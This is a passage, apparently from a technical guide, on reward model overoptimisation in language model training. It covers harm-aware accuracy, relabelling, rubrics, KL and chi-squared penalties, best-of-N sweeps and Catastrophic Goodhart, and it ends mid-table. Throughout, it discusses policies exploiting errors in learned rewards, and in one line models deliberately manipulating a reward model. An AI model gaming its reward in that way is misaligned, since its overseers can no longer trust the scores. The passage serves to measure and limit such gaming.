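Ordinary accuracy counts every misordered pair equally. Shang and colleagues propose a harm-aware accuracy that doesn't count a misordering as an error if the rejected answer's learned score is below the policy's average learned score for that prompt. They estimate the average from ten sampled outputs. Suppose the average is 1. If the preferred answer scores 0.2 and the rejected one 0.6, ordinary accuracy counts an error and the harm-aware version doesn't, because training would make both answers less likely. If they score 1.1 and 1.5, both versions count an error.

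This rule also leaves one serious mistake unpenalised. If the preferred answer is the best one available, a score of 0.2 means that training will suppress it. The measure can't treat this case differently, because a test pair doesn't show whether its better answer is excellent or merely less bad than the other.

To test the measure, they trained four small language models with each of 13 public reward models, repeating every combination three times. ArmoRM again supplied the true score, and the prompts came from UltraFeedback. Harm-aware accuracy usually predicted the rise in true score better than ordinary accuracy did, and using it to choose a reward model usually lost less true score. Giving more weight to test pairs that the policy was likely to produce did not consistently help.

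The improvement was modest. On test pairs that used the training prompts, no version of accuracy had a rank correlation above 0.4 with the results, and some correlations were negative. On RewardBench2, a newer public benchmark, the correlations were negative. Results for four of the reward models show how little a single accuracy score can predict.

| Reward model | RewardBench2 score | Accuracy on training prompts | Llama 3B | Llama 1B | OLMo 1B | Qwen 1.7B |
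|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-V2-Llama-8B | 84.1 | 79.6% | +0.24 | +0.36 | +0.21 | +2.18 |
| GRM-Llama-3B | none listed | 85.0% | +0.37 | +0.46 | +0.22 | +2.26 |
| InternLM2-1.8B | 39.0 | 82.8% | +0.22 | −1.95 | +0.28 | −0.97 |
| RM-Gemma-2B | 30.6 | 77.8% | +0.33 | +0.40 | +0.28 | +2.01 |

The last four columns give the change in true score for each of the four policies. The Skywork model had the highest benchmark score of the 13 reward models but came second to last for two of the policies. RM-Gemma-2B had the lowest benchmark score but came second for the same two.

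The InternLM2 reward model is the most worrying case. It was the best of the 13 for OLMo but severely damaged two other policies. Its ordinary accuracy doesn't depend on the policy, so it was the same in every case. Its harm-aware accuracy was 85.4% for OLMo and 85.0% for the Llama model that it damaged. Four other reward models had lower harm-aware accuracy for that Llama model, yet all four improved it. Presumably the damaged policies moved to kinds of output that the test pairs didn't include. Shang and colleagues suggest a similar, more general explanation, that benchmarks often lack relevant outputs and that rankings carry only coarse information about the true score.

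The true score here was also a reward model, so it may share some of the tested models' mistakes. The researchers saw similar trends when they used a different reward model as the true score and when GPT models judged the outputs. Benchmark accuracy can still help a developer draw up a shortlist. To choose from it, the developer needs to train the actual policy briefly with each candidate and then collect new judgements of the results.

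### Label what the policy now produces

Once judges have found overrated outputs, the most direct repair is to add their judgements to the training data and refit the reward model. Developers periodically collect human feedback on the current policy's outputs, update the reward model and continue training. Zhang and colleagues describe this as the standard remedy for overoptimisation, but note that it is slow and costly.

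Comparing pairs of the policy's own outputs works because optimisation has made the reward model's mistakes common there. Suppose again that half of the policy's replies are flawed and half are good. Among 100 random pairs, about 50 contain one of each, and people would prefer the flawed reply in only about 13 of those. This is strong evidence against a reward model that predicts the flawed reply should win nearly all 50. By contrast, 100 pairs from the reference model have only a 0.02% chance of containing even one flawed reply.

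Razin and colleagues found that a reward model's accuracy depends on where its training comparisons come from. A reward model trained only on UltraFeedback's outputs ordered 76% of UltraFeedback pairs correctly, but only 59% of pairs produced by the starting policy. Training only on the policy's own pairs raised accuracy on the policy's pairs to 66% but lowered accuracy on UltraFeedback pairs to 63%. A mixture in which three quarters of the prompts used the policy's own pairs kept nearly all of the gain, with 65.6% accuracy on the policy's pairs and 73% on UltraFeedback pairs. Reward models that were accurate on UltraFeedback but not on the policy's outputs tended to cause overoptimisation.

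New labels should therefore supplement the old ones, and developers need to collect them regularly. Repairing the reward model changes which outputs score highest, and further training will move the policy toward those outputs. A developer who retrains the reward model once and then optimises much harder is again relying on scores that nobody has checked.

### Learning from stronger models' answers

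Relabelling can teach a reward model to reject the policy's bad outputs, but it helps less with recognising excellent ones, because the policy seldom produces any. Zhang and colleagues found that filling this gap with answers from a stronger language model can backfire. They trained reward models on pairs of answers to medical questions, with GPT-4.1 choosing the better answer in each pair, and then used the reward models to train Qwen3-8B-Base, a small open model. They measured the trained model's win rate against Qwen3-8B, a finished version of the same model, and its score on HealthBench, which grades medical answers against criteria written by experts.

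| Source of the reward model's training pairs | Win rate | HealthBench |
|---|---|---|
| The policy's own starting model | 26.8% | 0.304 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, a stronger model | 22.4% | 0.280 |
| Both | 30.7% | 0.303 |

Pairs from the stronger model alone gave worse results on both measures. Adding them to the policy's own pairs raised the win rate by four points but left HealthBench unchanged. The researchers infer that the extra pairs trained the reward model to favour superficial features that appeal to a language-model judge. This is probably because two answers from a strong model both get the basic medicine right, so they often differ mainly in emphasis or polish. A reward model trained on such pairs learns to reward polish, and the pairs contain few of the mistakes that the weaker policy makes. More data may overcome this, since the experiment used about 5,000 pairs of each kind and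 other teams have trained successful reward models on up to 20 million.

They instead use the strong answers to write a rubric, a list of yes-or-no criteria for each prompt with weights from 1 to 3. A second language model checks an answer against each criterion, and the learned score is the weighted share of criteria that the answer meets. A stronger model's style then raises the score only if a criterion mentions it.

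A rubric that a language model writes from the prompt alone tends to give all good answers the same score. To separate them, Zhang and colleagues score a pool of strong answers with the current rubric, take the top two, and ask GPT-4.1 to revise the rubric to distinguish them. They repeat this for several rounds. In one example, two answers both correctly diagnosed a dangerous blood clot behind the eyes and tied at 18 points out of 20. A new criterion required a call for urgent imaging to confirm the diagnosis, which only one answer included. After that and other changes, the scores were 25 and 22 out of 27.

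| Rubric | Health win rate | Finance win rate | HealthBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written from the prompt only | 21.7% | 37.2% | 0.300 |
| Refined with one pair from a weaker model | 22.4% | 39.1% | 0.291 |
| Refined with one pair from a strong model | 26.5% | 42.2% | 0.316 |
| Refined with four such pairs | 31.4% | 48.9% | 0.335 |
| Refined with four pairs from 16 different models | 34.4% | 49.6% | 0.351 |

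The quality of the answers and the number of rounds both mattered. The initial rubric did worse on health questions than the ordinary reward model trained on the policy's own pairs, so a rubric is no improvement until it is refined. In longer runs, policies trained with the initial rubric, or with one round of refinement, peaked early and then declined rapidly. Repeated refinement using varied answers made the decline start much later but did not prevent it.

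GPT-4.1 both proposed the rubrics and judged which answers won. Zhang and colleagues used the same model for both so that disagreement between proposer and judge wouldn't affect the comparison between rubrics. The win rates therefore measure how well a rubric captures GPT-4.1's preferences, including any mistaken ones. The rise on HealthBench is better evidence that the answers improved.

Even the refined rubrics were poor at ordering good answers. On pairs of answers from the stronger Qwen3-8B, agreement with GPT-4.1, counting ties as errors, rose from 40% with the initial rubric to 49% with the one refined using four strong pairs. The rubric refined using more varied answers had slightly lower agreement, at 48%, but trained the better policy, so accuracy was an imperfect guide to policy quality even when measured on good answers.

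### Choose which outputs to label

Human judgements cost far more than samples, so a developer must choose which outputs to have judged. In *Uncertainty-Guided Reward Labeling for Reinforcement Learning under Limited Feedback*, Zhang, Chaudhari and da Silva (2026) study this choice for systems that learn tasks such as navigation from a fixed log of past actions, where only a few logged steps can get a reward label. They bound how far the learned policy falls short of the best one by the sum of two terms. The first depends only on the log, so labelling can't change it. The second is proportional to the root-mean-square uncertainty about rewards, averaged over the situations the best policy would visit.

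Labels are therefore most valuable where the reward model is uncertain and a good policy would go. Choosing by uncertainty alone can waste labels on situations that no good policy would reach, while choosing only situations that lead to high predicted rewards goes wrong when the predictions are wrong. Nobody knows the best policy in advance, so the method uses the current policy's estimate of which situations are valuable, looks for uncertain steps that lead to them, and updates both after every label. The reported performance is nearly the same as with full labelling, with only a few labels.

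They didn't test language models, but a developer could adapt their rule by multiplying each reference sample's weight, exp(score/β), by the square of the uncertainty about its score, and sending the outputs with the largest products to the judges. The developer could estimate that uncertainty from the disagreement between several separately trained reward models.

Their bound depends only on the best policy's route because their learner lowers uncertain reward estimates, which keeps unfamiliar situations from looking better than they are. An ordinary reward model doesn't lower its estimates in this way. Several reward models trained on the same data may also overrate the same outputs, and because the models agree, the rule would give those outputs low priority. Some of the labelling budget should therefore go to outputs drawn at random from the current policy.

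## Decide how hard to optimise

Relabelling repairs the errors that judges have found. How many of the remaining errors reach the policy's outputs depends on how hard the developer optimises, which the developer controls through β, N or the length of training. A safe value in one project is a poor guide to what is safe in another, so the developer has to find one by measurement. Theory and past experiments help mainly by showing where to look and which mistakes do the most harm.

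### How β, N and training length set the distance

For best-of-N there is a formula for the divergence. Suppose that no two outputs tie, and rank the reference's outputs by learned score from 0 to 1. Best-of-N makes an output at rank u more probable by a factor of N × u^(N−1). Averaging the logarithm of that factor over the winning outputs gives

KL = ln N − (N − 1)/N

Best-of-N sampling moves the output distribution 1.4 nats from the reference model for N = 10, 5.9 for N = 1,000 and 8.2 for N = 10,000. At large N, drawing ten times as many samples adds about 2.3 nats. The distance doesn't depend on the reward model's quality, so best-of-1,000 moves just as far from the reference with a useless score as with a perfect one.

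The formula also requires every output to have a probability much lower than 1/N, which is usually true of long replies but not of one-word answers. Otherwise the formula gives only an upper limit on the divergence. *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* (2024) gives a tighter limit, the average over the winning outputs of ln((1 − (1 − ref(y))^N)/ref(y)). For example, if a question has only two possible replies, each with probability one half, best-of-1,000 returns the higher-scored one almost every time. The true divergence is ln 2, or about 0.7 nats, but the simple formula gives 5.9.

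The divergence that a given β produces depends on the distribution of learned scores. If they are normal with variance v, the reweighted policy has a divergence of v/(2β²), which is 8 nats for v = 1 and β = 0.25. If they are uniform with the same variance, the same β gives only 1.6 nats, because a uniform distribution has no rare, very high scores for the policy to move toward.

In reinforcement learning, the distance also depends on when training stops. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* reports that, without a KL penalty, the divergence grew roughly with the square of the number of training steps. Adding a penalty made the true score level off earlier, but at any given divergence the true score was about the same with or without it. The penalty worked much like stopping early, though Gao and colleagues warn that this result may be sensitive to the training settings.

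Gao and colleagues also found that reinforcement learning needed far more divergence than best-of-N, both to improve the policy and to overoptimise it. Training changes a policy in many ways unrelated to the reward, and each change adds to the divergence. So even if best-of-N works well at 5 nats, 5 nats may not be the right limit for a training run. When they plotted the true score against the learned score instead of against the divergence, the two methods looked much more alike.

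### The curves of 2022

Gao and colleagues wanted to measure overoptimisation without paying for huge numbers of human judgements. They used a reward model with 6 billion parameters as the true score and had it label 100,000 pairs of outputs. They then trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on those labels, and optimised GPT-3-style policies against them. With d for the square root of the KL divergence, these curves fitted the gain in true score:

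best-of-N: gain = d × (a − b × d)

reinforcement learning: gain = d × (a − b × ln d)

The constants a and b differ between the two methods and depend on the reward model. The best-of-N curve, chosen using data up to N = 1,000, correctly predicted results up to N = 60,000.

Setting the slope to zero gives the peak. For best-of-N it is at d = a/(2b), and the whole gain has disappeared by the time the divergence is four times its value at the peak. For reinforcement learning the peak is at d = exp(a/b − 1), and the gain disappears at about 7.4 times the peak divergence. Both curves are fairly flat near the top:

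| Divergence, compared with the peak | Gain kept, best-of-N | Gain kept, reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| Half | 91% | 95% |
| The same | 100% | 100% |
| Twice | 83% | 92% |
| Four times | 0% | 61% |

Stopping too early therefore does less harm than stopping too late. A developer who is unsure where the peak lies loses little by aiming for half the estimated divergence.

The constants improved smoothly as reward models grew. For reinforcement learning, a hardly changed and b fell, which moves the peak further out and makes it higher. Policies with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters peaked at almost the same divergence, although the larger one had less to gain. Reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were barely better than chance. More data helped beyond that, but no clean law was found for how much.

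These experiments are somewhat dated because they used models from the GPT-3 generation. The true score also came from a reward model, so the experiments leave out any gap between the labels and what people really want. The researchers didn't expect their models to be capable of deliberately manipulating a reward model, and they caution that the curves may not hold for models that are.

The shape of the curve has held in at least one other setting. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) fitted the reinforcement learning formula to the win rates of policies trained on preferences without a separate reward model. The formula's typical error was half that of a quadratic in the divergence.

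### How much optimisation the data can support

*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) addresses the missing law for data by deriving two limits on the gain in true score. It assumes that the true scores of different outputs are independent and normally distributed, with standard deviation σ.

A policy whose divergence from the reference is at most K nats can raise the average true score by at most σ × √(2K). The comparisons set a second limit, because M comparisons involve at most 2M outputs and, under the independence assumption, provide no information about any others. If a fraction p of outputs is relevant to a given prompt, the policy can at best pick the top one of about 2pM known outputs, which limits the gain to σ × √(2 ln(1 + 2pM)). The smaller of the two limits applies.

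They are equal when K = ln(1 + 2pM). With 300,000 comparisons and p = 0.001, K is 6.4 nats, and further divergence can't raise the limit. Nobody knows p for a real dataset, so how K grows with M is more useful than its exact value. Ten times as many comparisons support about 2.3 more nats, which for best-of-N means about ten times as many draws.

To test the dependence on data, Aouad and colleagues used a 70-billion-parameter reward model as the true score and trained reward models of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters on M of its comparisons, with M ranging from 600 to 300,000. They recorded the highest true score that best-of-N reached for any N up to 8,192. For the smallest reward model, a curve in √(ln M) explained 99.2% of the variation in this score, against 80% for √M and 57% for M. A curve in ln M explained 99.0%, and it fit slightly better than √(ln M) when the labels were noisy. For the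 two larger reward models, √(ln M) fit significantly better than ln M. The evidence that the highest true score grows very slowly with M is strong, but the exact form of that growth is less certain.

The theory explains why gains level off, but it is less good at explaining why they fall. In the theory, the reward model gives each output its expected true score given the data, so optimising harder never lowers the average true score. A real reward model also generalises to outputs nobody compared, and can overrate a whole style of answer as a result. The rule for setting K therefore gives a starting budget, and the policy may begin to deteriorate before reaching it.

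### A huge learned score at almost no divergence

A tight divergence budget can completely fail to limit the effect of errors in the learned reward when the learned score is heavy-tailed under the reference. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso prove this in *Catastrophic Goodhart* with a three-step construction.

1. Choose a high threshold t.
2. Raise the probability of scoring above t to c/t, where c is the average score to be reached. Keep the relative probabilities of the outputs on each side of the threshold unchanged.
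3. Increase t. The average learned score stays at about c or higher, while the divergence shrinks towards zero.

Take a reference whose chance of scoring above t is 1/t² for every t from 1 upwards. Its average score is 2. A score above one million has a chance of one in a trillion. Suppose a policy puts 0.1% of its probability there. Its average score is then at least 0.001 × 1,000,000 = 1,000, and its divergence is

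0.001 × ln(0.001/10^−12) + 0.999 × ln(0.999) = 0.0207 − 0.0010 ≈ 0.02 nats

The table repeats the calculation for other thresholds, always with an average score of at least 1,000.

| Threshold | Reference probability above it | Policy's probability above it | KL divergence (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10^−8 | 10% | 1.5 |
| 100,000 | 10^−10 | 1% | 0.17 |
| 1,000,000 | 10^−12 | 0.1% | 0.02 |
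| 1,000,000,000 | 10^−18 | 0.0001% | 0.00003 |

In the last two rows, at least 99.9% of the policy's outputs are distributed as they were before. If the enormous scores are errors, the policy is hardly any better than the reference, even though its learned score has risen 500-fold.

This works because the KL divergence needed to move probability to a rare group grows only with the logarithm of the group's rarity, as in the earlier threshold calculations. As outputs get rarer, heavy-tailed scores rise faster than that logarithm, while normal scores rise more slowly. With normal scores, a divergence of 0.02 nats can raise the mean score by at most √(2 × 0.02) = 0.2 standard deviations.

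In the heavy-tailed example, the normalising constant Z, which is the average of exp(score/β) over the reference, is infinite, so no reweighted policy exists. The penalised objective is unbounded at any β. But the theorem proves only that these useless policies exist, not that training will find them. Kwa and colleagues think training under an ordinary penalty is more likely to find policies with a large divergence and better outputs. They worry more about a fixed cap on the divergence, because a policy at the cap can raise its learned score by making its rare errors more extreme while its ordinary outputs get worse.

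### Light tails and independence

Light-tailed errors that are independent of true quality are less worrying. Kwa and colleagues show that, with such errors, the optimal policy's average true score grows without limit as β goes to zero, provided true quality has no upper limit. For normal errors, this follows from the earlier result that independent noise doesn't change the reweighted policy's distribution of true scores at a given β.

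Independence is essential here, and an error that averages zero at every level of quality is not enough. In their counterexample, true quality is normal with a standard deviation of 1. Outputs with a quality between −1 and 1 have a normal error with a standard deviation of 2, and all others have no error. Now keep only outputs whose learned score exceeds a threshold, and raise the threshold. Nearly all the survivors soon come from the middling group, because a large error is a far commoner route to a high score than exceptional quality. Average quality therefore can't keep growing. (The paper gives its limit as 0, but the limit is 1, since the best of the middling outputs need the smallest error to pass.)

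Kwa and colleagues suspect that this kind of dependence explains the declines that Gao and colleagues observed. To see whether heavy tails could plausibly explain them instead, they examined two open reward models. Starling 7B-alpha's scores for 16,000 outputs from a Llama chat model looked roughly normally distributed, as did the other, smaller model's scores for random strings of tokens. Starling's scores for random strings were harder to classify.

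They also searched for token strings that Starling scored very highly. The best one they found was so improbable under the reference model that using it for 1% of replies would add about 13 nats of KL divergence and raise the average learned score by less than 0.03. A search can't cover every string, though, and light-tailed scores are only indirect evidence of light-tailed errors. On this evidence, dependence between error and quality is the more pressing concern for current reward models.

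Developers can rule out the unbounded case by capping the scores. If the scores lie within a range R, then by Pinsker's inequality a policy at divergence K from the reference model can change any average score by at most R × √(K/2). That limit is a tenth of the range at 0.02 nats and the whole range at 2 nats, so it guarantees nothing at the divergences that most developers use. A cap also has to be low to help. In the earlier three-group example, flawed replies needed a learned score of 2.94 to make up half of the policy's output at β = 0.2, so a cap of 3 would not have prevented it. Where the true stakes are heavy-tailed, capping also introduces an error, because a trading system with capped rewards can receive the same penalty for a ruinous loss as for a large one.

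### When best-of-N turns

The earlier formula of Yano and colleagues estimates the turning point for questions with right and wrong answers. If right answers score 1 higher on average, the estimate is about 7 draws when the standard deviation of scores is 0.5 larger for wrong answers than for right ones, and about 3,000 draws when it is 0.25 larger. The formula approximates the highest of N normal scores by the mean plus √(2 ln N) standard deviations.

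The estimate is very sensitive to its inputs. If the extra spread is 0.3 instead of 0.25, 3,000 becomes 260. If it is 0.2, 3,000 becomes 270,000. The formula is also only a first approximation, and Yano and colleagues don't rely on it below 32 draws. Integrating the normal distributions numerically gives the actual accuracy, here for a reference that is right half the time:

| N | Accuracy, extra spread of 0.25 | Accuracy, extra spread of 0.5 |
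|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 50% |
| 5 | 70% | 65% |
| 30 | 74% | 57% |
| 3,000 | 64% | 12% |

With the larger spread, accuracy peaks at about 5 draws, close to the 7 the formula gives. With the smaller spread, it peaks at about 30 draws, a hundredth of the 3,000 the formula gives, and by 3,000 it has fallen 10 points. It doesn't fall back to 50% until about N = 50,000, because √(2 ln N) overstates the highest of 3,000 normal scores by nearly half a standard deviation. A developer should treat the formula as a sign that accuracy will eventually fall, and expect the best N to be well below the value it gives.

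As optimisation increases, accuracy falls at first and recovers later if right answers score lower on average than wrong ones but their scores have the longer upper tail.

Yano and colleagues turn the formula into a stopping rule that works without knowing the correct answers. After at least 32 draws, the rule fits two overlapping normal distributions to the scores and treats the one with the higher mean as the right answers. It stops drawing if the other distribution has the larger spread and the estimated turning point has passed. They tested it on public datasets with 10,000 answers to each mathematics or programming problem. The rule raised accuracy and saved computation on problems where more draws eventually lowered accuracy, but it didn't raise accuracy on problems where more draws kept helping. It depends on scores that separate right from wrong answers, so it doesn't apply to open-ended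 writing.

### Soft best-of-N

A developer can also keep N large but not always pick the highest-scored output. *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens* (Aminian, Shenfeld and colleagues, 2025) analyses soft best-of-N, which draws N outputs and picks one at random with probability proportional to exp(score/β). (The paper's β is 1/β in the notation used here.) Soft best-of-N becomes ordinary best-of-N as β goes to zero, and returns a random draw from the reference at very large β. With β fixed, it approaches the reweighted policy as N grows.

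If learned scores lie within a range R, its divergence is at most

ln(N / (1 + (N − 1) × exp(−R/β)))

For N = 1,000 and R = 1, that is 1.0 nats at β = 1, 2.0 at β = 0.5 and 4.9 at β = 0.2, compared with 5.9 for ordinary best-of-N.

Randomising helps when an overrated output leads by a small amount. At β = 0.2, a false lead of 0.1 multiplies the odds of picking that output over its rival by only 1.6, whereas ordinary best-of-N would always pick it over the rival. A false lead of 2 multiplies the odds by 22,000, so randomising makes almost no difference. Limiting N protects against rare, badly overrated outputs. The flawed replies that appear once in a million reference samples can make up at most 0.1% of outputs when N is 1,000, even if the reweighted policy with the same β would produce them half the time.

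Aminian and colleagues bound the regret of ordinary and soft best-of-N. Ordinary best-of-N has the better bound when the learned score is accurate, but soft best-of-N can have the better one at a suitable β when the score contains errors. A better bound doesn't guarantee a better result, but their experiment was consistent with the bounds. They had a small OLMo model answer prompts from a safety test set, and a language model judged the answers. With a weak reward model, quality declined at large N, and soft best-of-N's random selection reduced the decline. To choose β, the developer still has to measure how bad the reward model is.

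### Running a sweep

A sweep tests settings from weak to strong optimisation, with independent judges assessing each one. Much of the sweep needs no training, because one large set of samples from the reference model can be used to approximate many settings.

1. **Collect the samples.** Choose prompts that played no part in training the reward model, draw a large pool of outputs for each and score them all. Aouad and colleagues used 128 prompts with 8,192 outputs each.
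2. **Choose evenly spaced settings.** For best-of-N, N = 1, 4, 16, 64, 256 and 1,024 gives divergences of 0, 0.6, 1.8, 3.2, 4.5 and 5.9 nats. For a KL penalty, start with a β that barely changes the policy and halve it each time. Record the divergence at every setting.
3. **Simulate each setting from the pool.** For best-of-N, draw N outputs at random from the pool and take the highest-scored. For the reweighted policy, pick outputs with probability proportional to exp(score/β). The pool should be several times larger than the largest N, or nearly every simulated winner will be the same output.
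4. **Get independent judgements.** Have people compare each setting's outputs with ordinary reference outputs for the same prompts, without seeing the scores or the setting. A second reward model trained on the same data is a poor substitute.

With 400 comparisons at each setting, the standard error is 2.5 percentage points for a win rate near 50% and about 3.5 points for the difference between two settings. Small differences between neighbouring settings will therefore mostly be noise, and a rule fixed in advance keeps the developer from reading too much into them.

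A reasonable rule is to continue until the win rates at two settings in a row are more than two standard errors below the best so far. Requiring two guards against a single unlucky result, though it could still miss a late recovery like the one described above. A dangerous output should end the sweep at once, whatever the win rate. The developer should then choose the weakest setting whose win rate is within one standard error of the best. This deliberately stops short of the apparent peak, but lowers the win rate only slightly if the curve is as flat there as in the 2022 experiments. Because the best of several noisy results is probably overstated, the developer should judge the chosen setting again on new prompts.

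For reinforcement learning, the simulated results suggest only a range of β. The developer then trains with one or two values from that range and measures the judged win rate of copies of the policy saved during training. If the divergence grows with the square of the number of steps, copies saved at equal intervals are evenly spaced in d, the scale on which Gao and colleagues fitted their curves. The developer also records each copy's learned score. If that score keeps rising while the judged win rate stays flat, the policy has probably begun to exploit errors in the learned reward.

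The results also need examining prompt by prompt, because an average can hide differences between prompts. Suppose half of the prompts behave like the first column of the accuracy table and half like the second. Of the four values of N shown, 5 gives the highest average accuracy, at 68%. However, the first half would do better with 30 draws, at which point the second half would already have lost 8 points. In the data of Yano and colleagues, wrong answers had the higher average score on 11% of questions, so extra draws lowered accuracy on those questions from the start.

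The developer can't detect such differences from one comparison per prompt, but can group prompts by type, such as medical questions, code or creative writing, and calculate a separate curve for each, or collect repeated judgements on a smaller set of prompts. If one group declines while the others improve, the developer can choose a separate N for it. A single training run has one policy for every prompt, so the developer can either stop when the first important group starts to decline or repair the reward model for that group before continuing.

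## Choose a penalty that limits rare, overrated outputs

Besides using a sweep to tune a penalty's strength, a developer can change the kind of penalty. The KL penalty gives weak protection against outputs that are both very rare and very overrated, because an output's probability grows exponentially in score/β. With a chi-squared penalty, the probability grows only in proportion to the score, and a cap on the probability ratio keeps it within a fixed multiple of the output's probability under the reference model. Both keep rare mistakes rare, but neither does much to reduce mistakes that the reference model already makes often.

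### From exponential to linear growth

The chi-squared divergence of a policy π from the reference is ½(C − 1), where C is the policy's coverage coefficient, the average of π(y)/ref(y) over its own outputs. The objective becomes

J(π) = (average of s(y) over outputs drawn from π) − β × ½(C − 1)

Some papers leave out the ½, which makes the same β twice as strong.

To find the best policy, consider moving a little probability onto output y. The average score rises at the rate s(y), and the penalty rises at the rate β × π(y)/ref(y). At the optimum, no transfer of probability between two outputs can help, so s(y) − β × π(y)/ref(y) must have the same value, λ, for every output that the policy still produces. Rearranging gives

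π(y) = ref(y) × max(0, (s(y) − λ)/β)

where λ is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to one. If every output keeps some probability, λ is the reference's average score minus β.

With a KL penalty, the ratio of an output's probability under the policy to its probability under the reference model grows exponentially with its score, because the penalty for adding probability rises only with the logarithm of that ratio. If scores span a range of width R, this ratio can reach at most exp(R/β) with the KL penalty and 1 + R/β with the chi-squared penalty. With R = 1 and β = 0.05, those limits are 485 million and 21.

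The chi-squared policy also gives zero probability to every output that scores below λ. It can therefore rule out a good output that the reward model badly underrates, whereas a KL penalty would leave that output a small probability.

### The flawed replies again

The earlier example has a prompt with three groups of replies. Under the reference model, ordinary replies have a probability of 99% and a score of 0, good replies have a probability of 1% and a score of 1, and flawed replies appear once in a million samples. Suppose the reward model gives the flawed replies a score of 1.46, which is just enough for them to make up half of the KL-penalised policy's outputs at β = 0.05.

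The reference's average score is 0.01, so the chi-squared penalty with the same β gives λ = 0.01 − 0.05 = −0.04. Good replies become (1 + 0.04)/0.05 = 20.8 times as probable as under the reference, and flawed ones become (1.46 + 0.04)/0.05 = 30 times as probable, which brings their share to thirty in a million.

| Penalty | β | Ordinary | Good | Flawed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KL | 0.1 | 0.4% | 98.6% | 1.0% |
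| KL | 0.05 | under 0.1% | 50% | 50% |
| KL | 0.01 | under 0.1% | under 0.1% | over 99.9% |
| Chi-squared | 0.05 | 79% | 21% | 0.003% |
| Chi-squared | 0.01 | 0% | 99.98% | 0.015% |
| Chi-squared | 0.001 | 0% | 99.94% | 0.06% |
| Chi-squared | 0.00001 | 0% | 95.4% | 4.6% |

At β = 0.05, the chi-squared policy avoids the flawed replies but hardly improves on the reference. The same β doesn't make the two penalties equally strong, because it multiplies different quantities. Moving all of the probability to the good replies gives a KL divergence of ln(100) = 4.6 but a chi-squared divergence of ½(100 − 1) = 49.5. Multiplied by 0.05, the KL penalty is 0.23 points, well below the one point of score that the move gains, while the chi-squared penalty is 2.5 points. A developer who switches penalties therefore has to run a new sweep over β.

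The two penalties differ most in how fast they grow as outputs become rarer under the reference model. Moving all of the policy's probability to the flawed replies would give a KL divergence of 13.8, three times as much as moving it all to the good ones. The chi-squared divergence would be about 500,000, which is 10,000 times as much as for the good replies.

With a well-chosen β, the KL penalty does nearly as well here, giving 98.6% good replies at β = 0.1. The main advantage of the chi-squared penalty is that it works over a wider range of β relative to the size of β. Good replies make up at least 95% of the policy's output for β between about 0.00001 and 0.0105 under the chi-squared penalty, but only between about 0.07 and 0.13 under the KL penalty. The chi-squared penalty also tolerates much larger errors. Flawed replies would make up half of the KL policy's output at β = 0.1 if their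 learned score were 1.92, but they would need a score of about 5,000 to make up half of the chi-squared policy's output at β = 0.01.

### Why the penalty amounts to pessimism

The chi-squared penalty has a close connection to the coverage bound, by which a policy's average error is at most √(C × E²). A policy's average true score is therefore at least its average learned score minus √(C × E²). For any β above zero, that square root is at most ½(β × C + E²/β), because a geometric mean never exceeds an arithmetic one. So

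average true score ≥ J(π) − β/2 − E²/(2β)

The last two terms don't depend on the policy, so maximising the chi-squared objective maximises a lower bound on the true score. Researchers call this approach pessimism in the face of uncertainty.

A guarantee follows from comparing the optimised policy with any other policy. The optimised policy has the higher J, and the comparison policy's learned score can understate its true score by at most √(C × E²), where C now belongs to the comparison policy. Putting these together gives

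regret ≤ √(C × E²) + β × C/2 + E²/(2β)

A large β makes the middle term large because the policy stays too close to the reference. A small β enlarges the last term, which covers overoptimisation. The best choice is β = E/√C, which gives a regret of at most 2E√C. With C = 10 and E = 0.01, β is 0.003 and the limit is 0.063. This limit shrinks in proportion to E, but best-of-N's guarantee for a fixed C does not. Huang and colleagues note in their analysis of best-of-N that no β gives the KL penalty the same guarantee in every case.

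### Inference-Time Pessimism

Huang and colleagues use the chi-squared solution to select outputs, a method they call Inference-Time Pessimism. Like best-of-N, it does not change the model's parameters.

1. **Draw and score.** Draw N outputs from the reference and score them with the reward model.
2. **Normalise.** Find the λ for which the average of max(0, (s − λ)/β) over the draws is 1. Start by assuming that every draw scores above λ, solve for λ, and drop the lowest-scored draws until the assumption holds.
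3. **Reject or accept.** Go through a set of draws in order. Accept each with probability max(0, (s − λ)/β)/M, where M is the largest weight that any score could have, and return the first that passes.

Suppose four draws have scores of 0, 0.2, 0.8 and 1, the maximum score is 1, and β = 0.1. Keeping all four gives λ = 0.4, which is above the two lowest scores, so those two must be dropped. Keeping only the top two gives λ = (1.8 − 0.4)/2 = 0.7, which is below both of their scores and above the other two. The draw scoring 0.8 then has a weight of 1 and the draw scoring 1 has a weight of 3, so M is 3. The method accepts an output scoring 0.8 a third of the time and an output scoring 1 every time, and on average it accepts a third of all draws.

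Sampling takes about M draws per answer, and M is at most about R/β. Rejection sampling for the KL-penalised policy could need as many as exp(R/β) draws. The formal guarantee requires N to exceed a constant multiple of (R/β) × ln(R/(β × E)), which is about 3,300 in the example with C = 10 and E = 0.01. Best-of-N needs fewer draws at its best setting, but no method can match the guarantee in every case with fewer than roughly 1/E draws.

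Since β controls the strength, N only has to be large enough. Beyond that point, more draws can't lower performance below the guaranteed level, though performance can still fall if it started above that level. The developer also has to choose β without knowing C or E.

Coverage coefficients multiply across tokens, so small changes in wording can produce a large coefficient for the whole reply. If each token of a 200-token reply has a coefficient of 1.05, the whole reply has one of about 17,000, even though the KL divergence is only about 5 nats. A chi-squared penalty on whole replies would therefore be large even for the incidental changes in wording that training makes. Inference-Time Pessimism avoids this problem because it selects by score alone and makes no such changes. Chi-squared preference optimisation applies the same kind of penalty when training the policy directly on preferences.

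### Results with 8,192 draws

Huang and colleagues tested the new method on school mathematics (GSM8K), harder competition-style mathematics (MATH), and college mathematics and chemistry questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice benchmark. They generated about 20,000 answers to each question, then simulated the new method and best-of-N 50 times each on random subsets of those answers. They gave both methods 8,192 draws and reported the new method at its best β. This comparison favours the new method, because best-of-N could not use a smaller N.

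For Mistral-7B, the table shows the change in accuracy relative to the reference.

| Reward model | GSM8K, Pessimism | GSM8K, best-of-N | MATH, Pessimism | MATH, best-of-N |
|---|---|---|---|---|
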